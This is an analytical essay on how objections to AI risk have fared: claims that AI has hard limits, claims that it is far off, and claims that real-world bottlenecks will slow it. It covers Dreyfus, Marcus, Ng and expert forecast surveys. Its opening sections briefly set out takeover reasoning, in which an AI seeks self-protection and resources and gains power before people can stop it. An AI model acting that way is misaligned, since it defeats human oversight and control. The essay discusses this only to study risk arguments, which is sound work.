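# Why bottleneck objections to AI risk outlasted claims that AI had hit its limits or was far away

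## Three kinds of objection to AI risk, and what it means for one to age well

"AI risk" usually means the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will become far more capable than people and that people will lose control of it, with human extinction as the worst case. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that outdid people at all intellectual work would therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines would design still better ones, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

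By December 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race, sceptics had been answering such warnings for decades. Some said that machines could not do what the argument requires of them. Others said that powerful AI was too far off to be worth anyone's time. A third group accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that capable machines would be built, but said that the world around them would hold them back, because experiments, factory construction, court cases and changes in habit all take time. The first two objections have fared badly since then. Many people still make the third, which raises the question of whether it has lasted because it is true.

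### The argument, and where each objection strikes

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out Good's reasoning as three premises. The first is that there will be AI of at least human level before long. The second is that, if there is, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person will follow soon after. The third is that, if there is AI of that kind, superintelligence will follow soon after, meaning a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to continue.

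A superintelligent machine would be dangerous only if its goals conflicted with what people want and it gained the power to pursue them before anyone could stop it. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a chess computer with no goal except to play well would have reason to improve itself, protect itself and collect resources, since these would help it win. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) found that his argument strongly supports the claim that an AI could turn out this way, but gives weaker support to the claim that AIs in general very likely would.

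The premises leave open how long each generation of AI takes, and the speed of the whole process depends on that. If each generation is 10 per cent more capable than the one that designed it, 49 generations produce a hundredfold gain, since 1.1 to the 49th power is about 107. If a generation takes a week, the gain takes less than a year. If a generation takes two years, perhaps because each one needs new chip factories or long experiments, the gain takes about a century. The logic is the same in both cases, so Chalmers gets the speed from an extra premise, that the later machines will run on hardware much faster than a brain.

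A capability-ceiling claim is a claim that AI, or a type of AI, cannot do some stated thing. Its usual target is the premise that human-level AI will exist at all. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a well-known one in 1965, in a paper for the RAND Corporation that compared AI research to alchemy and suggested that "the boundary may be near" for what computers could do. Chalmers replied to such objections that nothing in the argument requires a conventional computer program. Dreyfus had attacked machines that follow explicit symbolic rules, and a machine that works in some other way might still reach human-level intelligence. Many ceiling claims have the same gap, because they concern one type of AI and the argument needs only some type to succeed.

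A remoteness claim is a claim that powerful AI is too many years away to need attention now. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made one in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), calling it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". This hardly contradicts Chalmers's premises. He thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but his argument defines "before long" broadly enough to include a few hundred years. A remoteness claim can therefore be true even if all his premises are true. It is an objection to the inference from "this will happen" to "somebody should work on it now". That inference also depends on how long the safety work will take, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy pointed out in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that this work may take even longer than powerful AI takes to arrive.

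A bottleneck claim is a claim that experiments, materials, law, institutions or habits will slow what AI achieves, however capable it is. The technology writer Kevin Kelly gave an early example in 2008 on the blog The Technium, where he observed that most experiments on living things "take calendar time" even for a super-intelligent AI. Such a claim is about the speed of change and is compatible with machines becoming super-intelligent. It may describe a bottleneck on building AI, in which case the 49 generations take decades, or a bottleneck on acting with AI, which limits what finished AI can change in the world. Someone who believes in bottlenecks on acting can accept Chalmers's conclusion and still expect no sudden seizure of power.

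The three kinds of objection can overlap. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10 per cent gain in one generation allows only 5 per cent in the next and 2.5 per cent in the one after. If the series continues forever, the total gain never passes about 21 per cent, so the slowdown also imposes a ceiling.

Sceptics have also raised objections outside these three kinds. Yampolskiy lists some three dozen objections under six headings, among them that people could always switch a dangerous machine off, that a superintelligence would be benevolent, and that other problems matter more. Yampolskiy is hostile to these objections and likens AI risk denial to climate denial, but the list is informative, perhaps unintentionally, because it has entries for "Too Far" and "Superintelligence is Impossible" but none for the bottleneck objection. The closest entry is the view that AI will take years to get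 from human level to superintelligence, which would leave time to prepare.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey with the same main title, likewise gives impossibility and time a section each. The section on time includes a remark by the computer scientist Michael Littman that massive superhuman intelligence would involve changes in the social, physical and intellectual fabric of society, and "changes like that take time". This is a bottleneck claim, but the survey groups it with claims that AI is far away. Any count of how each kind of objection has fared will therefore depend on how remarks like Littman's are classified.

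### What would count against each kind

To judge an old objection, we need to know what would have shown it to be wrong. A claim is falsifiable, in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, if someone can describe an observation that would refute it. "No computer will beat the world chess champion" is falsifiable, and it turned out to be wrong. "No computer will ever truly understand chess" may not be falsifiable, if the speaker would say the same thing whatever the computer did.

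Some of the most famous claims about the limits of AI cannot be refuted by any capability demonstration, meaning a public result that shows an AI system doing a task. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers messages in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding a word. Searle concluded that even a machine with all the behaviour of a human being would not understand anything merely by running a program. Other claims limit AI less than they seem to. Bruce Edmonds showed that no intelligence can outperform every other in every circumstance, but as Armstrong and colleagues noted, an algorithm could still beat every human in every situation a human would ever meet. So bottleneck claims are not alone in being hard to test, and a fair comparison has to set aside the claims about AI's limits that nothing could have refuted.

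Armstrong and colleagues count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, and they sort predictions into four types:

- Timelines and outcomes give dates for milestones. Their example is that an AI will pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, by 2000.
- Scenarios are conditional. If someone builds human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, for instance, mass unemployment will follow.
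- Plans are conditional too, but on somebody's decision to try a method, such as scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer.
- Issues and metastatements cover problems with some or all approaches to AI, and general statements about the field. Claims of sheer impossibility belong here.

The claim that something can never be done is a prediction. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to the law of conservation of energy, which implies that every perpetual motion machine anyone builds will fail. The three objections fit the classification as follows.

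| Kind of objection | What it attacks | Type of prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-ceiling claim | The premise that machines will match and pass people | Issues and metastatements | One machine of the stated type that does the stated thing |
| Remoteness claim | The inference that the matter needs attention now | Timelines and outcomes | Powerful AI well before the stated date |
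| Bottleneck claim | The premise that great change follows quickly | Scenarios | AI of the stated capability, followed by fast change |

Sceptics often make these three kinds of objection in reply to a plan, but none of the three is itself a plan. When Brooks considered the plan to simulate a whole human brain, he asked to first see a simulation of a simple worm's brain that produced all the worm's behaviours. Such a request is helpful because the other side learns what would begin to change the sceptic's mind.

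The right-hand column of the table doesn't show how much these claims differ in when they can be tested. A ceiling claim can be refuted as soon as it is made. A remoteness claim can also be refuted early, although one about the next few hundred years can't be fully confirmed until they have passed. A bottleneck claim about very capable AI has the form "if A happens, B will follow", so it can be tested only once A has happened. Kelly's condition was a machine smarter than any human. Until such a machine is at work, everyone expects the world to change slowly, including Kelly's opponents. Bottleneck claims with a nearer condition can be tested sooner. For example, a claim that an existing tool will need ten years to reach most hospitals can be tested over those ten years.

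### Four verdicts, and one phrase that blurs them

Events have refuted an old objection if something it ruled out has happened. They have confirmed it if what it predicted has happened, in a way that nothing later can undo. A claim can also have passed real tests and remain open to more, like the rule against perpetual motion, which is tested again each time an inventor tries to break it. Other claims have never been tested. For example, Armstrong and colleagues drew from Searle's paper the prediction that, other things being equal, a project using brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies only the functions of the mind. In 2014 they judged it too early to tell whether this was true.

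These verdicts apply to claims, not to the people who made them. Dreyfus predicted in 1965 that the optimism of the time would fade and that decent chess computers were still a long way off, and Armstrong and colleagues count both predictions as correct. They count his suggestion that AI was near a limit as a failure, since by 2014 computers could beat all humans at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Dreyfus later denied having called such achievements impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues judged him by his 1965 text. That seems right, because people misremember their own forecasts in their own favour.

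The case of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose 1999 book made many predictions for 2009, shows how much difference that favour can make. Nine volunteers judged 172 statements from the book for Armstrong and colleagues, and 42 per cent of their assessments were "true" or "weakly true". Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave scores of 102 out of 108 (94 per cent) and 127 out of 147 (86 per cent).

Saying that an objection has "aged well" means only that it has not been refuted. Events may have confirmed it, it may have passed several hard tests, or it may never have been tested. The difference matters to someone deciding how far to rely on the objection, because only the first two cases provide evidence for it. If it is untested, its supporters' long-held confidence adds little, since Armstrong and colleagues report that expert judgement is much worse when feedback is late or missing.

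Even careful people switch between these verdicts. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson partly defends his earlier scepticism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading voice on AI risk, had seemed to expect AI to arrive through a single great insight. Aaronson suggests that it was reasonable to doubt this, since no such insight came, but he grants that simply scaling up neural networks led to capabilities neither of them had foreseen. His defence is fair as far as it goes, but it also shows how a sceptic can appear right by choosing afterwards which version of the opposing view they had doubted.

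It is similarly imprecise to say, as people often do, that sceptics lost on games and narrow tests but won on practical uses, such as driving cars and replacing assembly-line workers. Even if they did, the slow arrival of practical uses does not by itself show which kind of objection was right. A robot that cannot do a factory job lacks the ability, so its failure supports a capability-ceiling claim. It would support a bottleneck claim only if the robot could do the job and something else kept it out of the factory. The driving example has also weakened, now that driverless taxis carry large numbers of paying passengers.

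### Three explanations for survival

There are three possible explanations for why bottleneck objections have outlasted the others. The simplest is that they are true, and events keep showing that the world does slow down capable AI. The second is that they were less exposed to test, where a claim's exposure is the chance that it would have failed by now if it were false. Ceiling claims about particular tasks had high exposure over the past decade, but conditional claims about machines that did not yet exist had very little, so they would have lasted whether or not they were true. The third is selective memory. People quote the objections that still sound sensible and forget the rest, so anyone who judges bottleneck objections by the ones still quoted commits survivorship bias.

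These explanations can all be true at once. Suppose that of ten bottleneck claims made in 2010, three were true and passed tests, five were never tested, and two failed and have been forgotten. An observer today would find eight claims, none refuted, and conclude that bottleneck objections have a perfect record, even though only three of the eight have been tested.

Each of the three explanations needs different evidence. If bottleneck objections lasted because they are true, there should be measurable delays in places that already have capable systems, and those delays should have causes other than the systems' own defects. If they lasted because events haven't tested them, a reader can find out by checking what condition each claim depended on and whether it has been met. Selective memory is the hardest to detect, because that means going back to what sceptics wrote at the time, including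 the bottleneck claims that failed and the claims about AI's limits that held.

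## Claims that AI cannot do something

The claim "No machine can do X" covers every machine, so a single machine that does X refutes it. No number of failures can prove it, because the next machine may succeed. Claims that AI cannot do something are therefore easier to refute than most predictions, and how easy depends on which machines the speaker means to include.

Some claims that AI cannot do something cover only the systems that exist at the time. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that the skills needed for charades were "far beyond anything AI can accomplish today". A later system that plays charades well would make this claim out of date but not false, because it was about 2021. Such a claim is wrong only if some system at the time could already do the task, but it misleads anyone who keeps repeating it or takes it for a forecast.

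Other claims cover every system of one design, including those not yet built, and can sometimes be proved. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) recounts how Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in a 1969 book that a neural network with a single layer cannot compute certain simple functions. One is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold, t. To compute exclusive or, it must not fire when both inputs are off, so t is at least 0. It must fire when either input is on alone, so each weight is greater than t. But then the two weights add up to more than 2t, which is at least t, so the neuron wrongly fires when both inputs are on. The proof still holds, but it doesn't apply to networks with a second layer, which can compute the function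 easily. Even so, the book helped turn the field away from neural networks for more than a decade.

The broadest claims cover every machine anyone will ever build, so a single machine can refute them, whatever method it uses. Adding a date narrows a claim. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Ceiling claims therefore don't always fail, and Levy's held because it covered only one player and one decade.

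### Dreyfus and Hofstadter on chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Two years before the deadline, Dreyfus (1965) reviewed the field's progress in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* and wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess." The chess program Simon built with two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and had mainly learned how complicated syntax and meaning are.

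Dreyfus was right about the systems of the day, but he went further and sorted intelligent activities into four areas. He thought digital computers could handle two of them, rote association and simple formal problems such as nim and draughts. They could manage complex formal problems, including chess and Go, only to a small extent. The fourth area included solving riddles, recognising distorted patterns and translating natural languages, and his table lists "None" for the kind of program that could do these things. He expected progress there to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only prototype was the human brain.

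Dreyfus used chess to argue from the failures of 1965 to a general limit. A chess program has to judge whether a piece is in danger. That depends on which pieces defend it, who is ahead and who is attacking, and some of these depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A human player settles the question as precisely as the moment requires. Dreyfus thought a digital computer must either fix a rough definition in advance and play crudely, or follow every dependence and get stuck in a loop. The limit would then be "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice".

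In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The weak step in Dreyfus's argument was the inference that crude definitions would lead to crude play. A rough judgement of each position was enough for a machine that could examine a very large number of them. The limit Dreyfus described did not exist, though Simon's prediction came true thirty years late.

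Armstrong and colleagues still call much of Dreyfus's 1965 paper "astoundingly prescient", and with reason. Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, predicted that computers would have trouble with ambiguity and context, which they did for decades. He also noticed that AI research kept moving from early success to large claims to unexpected difficulty. They think he went wrong mostly by pushing his predictions to extremes, and he did not foresee that researchers would find new methods. They quote him as writing "the boundary may be near", but the 1965 text has the firmer "is near".

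Dreyfus also mistook a limit of one kind of program for a limit of the digital computer itself. Programs that follow explicit symbolic rules did stall on language, much as he expected. He quoted with approval the mathematician Claude Shannon, who had asked for a computer "whose natural operation is in terms of patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". This is a fair description of modern neural networks, which run on digital computers. By 1988, as Chauvet notes, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart were defending the thinking behind neural networks against the symbolic school.

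Douglas Hofstadter made a narrower prediction. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he speculated that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. He thought any program that good would have general intelligence and might decline a game: "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalls finding this far-fetched even in 1979. Deep Blue refuted the prediction because it did nothing but play chess, and could not have answered whether a bishop on a black square might ever reach a white one.

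Davis was writing after an earlier match, which Kasparov had won. He thought that Hofstadter's prediction had already failed, since Deep Blue could beat almost anyone, but that in a deeper sense Hofstadter was "profoundly right". Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak, which was the kind of thinking that Hofstadter's book was about. Davis added that this point would stand even if a later program overcame that ability at chess. Deep Blue won the next match, which removed Davis's evidence for the deeper reading but did not refute that reading, because he had already said that a defeat would not count.

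### Marcus and the trophies

The best-documented recent case began in January 2020, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient. The article reports his tests of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages to continue text. Marcus typed the beginning of a passage and let the model finish it. GPT-2 gave a total of five trophies when one was added to two on a table, and 24 cookies when four plates held one each. It also described a speaker who had grown up on the Greek island of Mykonos as fluent in Creole. On a small benchmark that Marcus had made himself, it scored about 20.6 per cent.

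Marcus concluded that GPT-2 had no idea what it was talking about. He regarded it as a very large experiment in getting intelligence out of data with almost nothing built in. He thought the experiment had failed so far, and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. He was criticizing one design, the network that learns to predict text and improves by getting bigger, and did not claim that no machine would ever count trophies.

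In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, gave nine of the failed prompts to a newer version of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one marks. It now gave the correct totals of three trophies and four cookies, and answered that people from Mykonos speak Greek. Alexander also tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed when Marcus and Davis tested it in August 2020, and he gave the newer version 4.5 out of 6. He defended some of the remaining mistakes. For example, the program still described a speaker from Trenton, New Jersey, as fluent in Spanish, and Alexander pointed out that Americans rarely tell each other that they are fluent in English. When he reworded the prompt to ask for the person's most likely first language, the program answered English.

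Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, rightly objected that Alexander had retested only the prompts that the older program got wrong. The output varies from one attempt to the next, so a program that had not improved would still pass some of them on a second try. If it had an even chance on every prompt, it would pass about half. Retesting only the failures would also miss any questions that the program used to get right and now got wrong. When Davis went through the full set of questions from 2020, he found a much smaller improvement, and the program did worse on some questions. Marcus accepted that the chance of a right answer to any given example had gone up, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but he denied that there had been any "qualitative change".

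### Limits in late 2026

More than thirty years passed between Dreyfus's paper and Kasparov's defeat, while most of the items on Marcus's first list lasted less than two and a half years. The comparison is loose, since the tasks differ in difficulty, but published scores on recent tests show AI overcoming limits just as quickly. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2, which was allowed to use tools.

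The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work: it tests AI systems on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues found that the best system managed 2.5 per cent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2. No present system can do most of these projects yet, but anyone who relies on that should check it every few months.

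Mathematics provides the most striking case. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues distinguished goals that yield to steady effort, whose dates people can predict fairly well, from goals that need new ideas. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and they asked how anyone would predict when it would be solved. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved it. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), two organisations that support Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day.

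Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This refutes the claim that machines could contribute no ideas to a problem this deep, but it does not settle whether Claude could have found the proof without a mathematician's direction. Optimists have also been wrong about such problems. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, and the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was solved less than eleven months after the deadline.

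Famous cases may be unrepresentative, so it helps to have a list fixed in advance. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, from early 2026, is by a forecaster who had named ten tasks in January that AI probably could not yet do. The forecaster gave five of them an 80 per cent chance of being within AI's abilities by the end of the year, and the other five a 20 per cent chance. In August the forecaster scored the list.

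| Area | Task with an 80 per cent chance | August 2026 | Task with a 20 per cent chance | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of more than ten minutes, up to festival standard | Not done |
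| Designing games | Make a simple visual novel with two hours of play | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Unclear |

The estimates implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By mid-August it had clearly completed two of the easier ones and probably a third. Several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad. The mathematics paper was unclear because AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, but some readers doubted that they could explain the results well enough to write the paper unaided. The forecaster thought that AI was completing tasks 30 to 50 per cent faster than expected, but also pointed out that the list was biased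 towards tasks that are easy to specify, which are easier than most for AI. The wedding is the least clearly defined of the ten tasks, and AI was furthest from managing it.

### Clarifying a claim and changing it

When a machine does what a sceptic said it could not, the sceptic often replies that it did so without understanding. This can be a fair point. Mitchell observes that researchers name their tests after skills, such as reading comprehension, and that programs have beaten the human scores on several of these tests by picking up statistical patterns in the questions. The reply is useful in these cases because it implies something testable, that the score will drop when somebody changes the questions. Alexander made a small check of this kind by trying a similar example alongside each of Marcus's prompts, in case OpenAI had fed in the originals by hand.

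A reply to a failed prediction changes the subject if it makes no new prediction. Hofstadter later said, in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He objected that it had taught him nothing about how people play. That is a reasonable view of what AI research should be for, but his 1979 prediction was about which programs would win. Like Searle's Chinese room, his later objection sets no limit on what machines can do, and the argument for AI risk depends on what they can do.

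People could make a similar complaint about the Riemann proof. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it unreadable. But as Romero (2026) remarks in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, people now know that the hypothesis is true, even if they do not know why. Only human understanding is missing, and nobody had predicted that machines would be unable to go beyond it.

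Some sceptics say beforehand that success would not change their minds. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that each larger model would avoid the blunders of the one before, and added that even if it did, this would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence. He is right if "show" means "prove". But if failing a test is evidence against an idea, passing it has to be evidence for the idea. A person's confidence in an idea today should equal the average of what it would be after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose someone is 30 per cent confident that language models are on the way to general intelligence, and thinks the next model has a 60 per cent chance of failing a test. If a failure would lower that confidence to 20 per cent, a pass has to raise it to 45 per cent, since 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 45 = 30. So a sceptic who counted the wrong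 answer "five trophies" as evidence against GPT-2 has to count the right answer, three, as some evidence for its successor.

Marcus's main reply was that the real problem had always been reliability. The 2020 text supports him, because it repeatedly calls GPT-2's answers unreliable. He also said in 2022 that he and Davis had set the same goalposts in a 2019 book, before they had heard of GPT-2. His reply was a fair clarification, but a claim of unreliability is hard to test without a stated failure rate. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures in GPT-4's reasoning within a day of getting access to it. A system would have to be nearly perfect to pass that test, which most people would fail.

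Marcus set a better test in a second reply, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* He put the chance that AI needed a change of approach at 90 per cent, and promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a model that was just GPT-3 made bigger could watch whole films, read whole novels and answer subtle questions about the characters. The test specifies both the task and the design, so it is clear what would refute his claim. Today's leading systems are not simply GPT-3 made bigger, because companies have added other kinds of training and given the models tools. Marcus can therefore fairly say that scale alone was never enough, and he may be right. But that would be a limit on one design, like the limit Minsky and Papert described, and developers are free to change the design.

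Reliability is a real weakness of AI. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that, of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. Whether it "can do" the other ten depends on whether the phrase means solving a task sometimes or reliably, so anyone who claims that AI cannot do something should say at the start which they mean.

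Unreliability is a much weaker objection when results are easy to check. If a program succeeds on 30 per cent of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. If the task is a formal proof, a computer can pick out the attempt that worked. This approach doesn't work for running a wedding, which happens only once. The difference is probably part of the reason AI has overcome limits in mathematics much sooner than limits in logistics.

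Readers can tell a clarification from a changed claim by checking whether the sceptic stated the condition before the result came in. Marcus has since made this easier. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks and a panel of judges. If AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

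## Claims that powerful AI is too far off to matter

People who say powerful AI is far off accept that machines may one day do everything people can do, and disagree only about when. How soon their claim can be judged depends on the date they give. If someone said in 2015 that powerful AI would not arrive within 20 years, we will know by the end of 2035 whether they were right. A claim that it is hundreds of years away could be proved wrong next year, but nobody who hears it will live to see it confirmed.

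Some forecasts are so wide that they hardly count as claims that powerful AI is near or far. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes John McCarthy, a founder of AI, as saying in 1977 that it would take "five to 500 years". Nothing that happens between 1982 and 2477 could contradict this forecast.

### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the best-known claim of the last decade that powerful AI is too far off to matter. He made it in an interview with the website Fusion. The interview is still available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, and Robohub reposted it on 27 February 2015. Ng thought that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but he compared working on that now to working on overpopulation on Mars and said "it's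 just not productive". He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016 (Higginbotham, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, 2016) and again a year later (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

When the interviewer asked about the next 40 years, Ng gave no date but said that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He cited translation as evidence. Programs that translated English into Chinese had been trained on nearly all the parallel texts in the world, far more than any person could read, and still translated much worse than people. This was good evidence that the programs learned inefficiently, but weaker evidence that human-level AI was centuries away, because such programs can still become very good with enough data and computing power.

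A year later, *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (Shakirov, 2016) cited a neural network that scored 40.06 on a Chinese-to-English translation test on which human translators had scored 35.76. The result suggests that Ng's gap was closing quickly, though it doesn't prove that the network translated better than people, because the score measures how closely a translation's wording matches reference translations.

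Ng's forecast was also about sentience, which is slightly different from what worries people about AI risk. He doubted that AI was on a path to sentience, but a machine could have goals that conflict with ours, and the ability to pursue them, without being conscious. Even if he was right about sentience, the risk could still arrive within decades.

Shakirov wrote that the most common argument against thinking about long-term AI risks was that human-level AI is far off. He tried to rebut it by arguing for a reasonably high chance of human-level AI in 5 to 10 years. He estimated that neural networks already worked at about human level on the tasks that occupy 70 per cent of the brain's cortex. Since the cortex has a similar structure throughout, he expected them to reach that level on the remaining tasks within several years. Those ten years have passed, and no AI can do everything that people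 can. A sceptic who had said "not within ten years" in February 2015, a more modest claim than Ng's, would have been right.

### The early optimists

Sceptics in 2015 had good reason to distrust short timelines, because optimists had been wrong for sixty years. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, thought that ten carefully chosen people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language and forming abstractions. They were wildly wrong, but Armstrong and colleagues think their estimate would have seemed the most reliable one available at the time, because several of them had built computers or programming languages and they had divided the problem into sensible parts.

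In his most quoted forecast, Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the forecast to 1965, though Muehlhauser places it in 1960. Simon thought people would still have work, because he expected them to keep an advantage in rough manual jobs and face-to-face services. But he was wrong by decades about what machines would be able to do. I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, guessed in 1962 that it would come in 1978. By 1970 he had pushed his estimate back sixteen years and expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

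Many of their colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent correctly expected them to take more than 50.

Anyone who said in any year from 1956 to 2006 that a machine matching people at everything would not arrive within 20 years was right. This record is less impressive than it sounds, because all those predictions were right for the same reason, that no such machine exists in 2026. If one arrives in 2030, every such prediction made from 2010 onwards will fail at once, after half a century of correct ones.

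The largest collection of early forecasts gives sceptics more support. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, searched the literature on behalf of Armstrong and colleagues and found 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a timeline. When dates after 2100 were excluded, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else, and the dates did not converge over time. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the year they were made. Predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern, so forecasters seem to say "in about 20 years" more from habit than from knowledge of AI.

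The collection is narrow, however. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The figures for spread also exclude dates beyond 2100, and therefore the forecasts that most resemble Ng's. They show that the optimists were guessing, but not that the pessimists knew better. If experts predict no better than other people, Ng's skill at building AI did not make his "hundreds of years" more reliable either.

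### How expert estimates have moved

Since 2016, researchers who publish at leading AI conferences have answered nearly the same question in several large surveys, about when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist. This means that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. They told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so the dates leave out most of the delays that bottleneck sceptics have in mind.

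The table also includes two surveys that used other definitions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers 296 researchers who answered in 2019, and *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gives their median date. The newest survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from a panel that regularly answers questions.

| When asked | What would have to exist | Even chance by | Even chance that machines could do every occupation |
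|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2019 | Machines able to do almost all the tasks people do | 2060 | Not comparable |
| 2022 | As in 2016 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | As in 2016 | 2047 | 2116 |
| April–May 2026 | AI better than nearly all professionals at non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Not comparable |

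In 2016, researchers estimated that powerful AI was 45 years away. Their estimate fell to a little under 40 years in 2022 and 24 years in 2023, so the predicted date moved from 2061 to 2047 instead of receding by a year every year. Most of the drop came in the year between the last two estimates, which included the launch of ChatGPT.

The dates are much less reliable than they look. A job consists of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should be better at every job, yet the same surveys put the second more than 60 years after the first. The 2023 survey gives 2047 for tasks and 2116 for jobs, so a worried person and a sceptic can both quote it. The answers also depend on how the question is asked. People whom Grace and colleagues asked for the year when the chance would reach 50 per cent put it 17 years ahead, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years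 ahead.

The 2026 figure is based on a different definition and a different panel, so it may not show that experts have become more cautious again. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that this happens, the experts put the chance at 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Without that assumption, the chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional probability is 62.5 per cent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is in roughly 2057.

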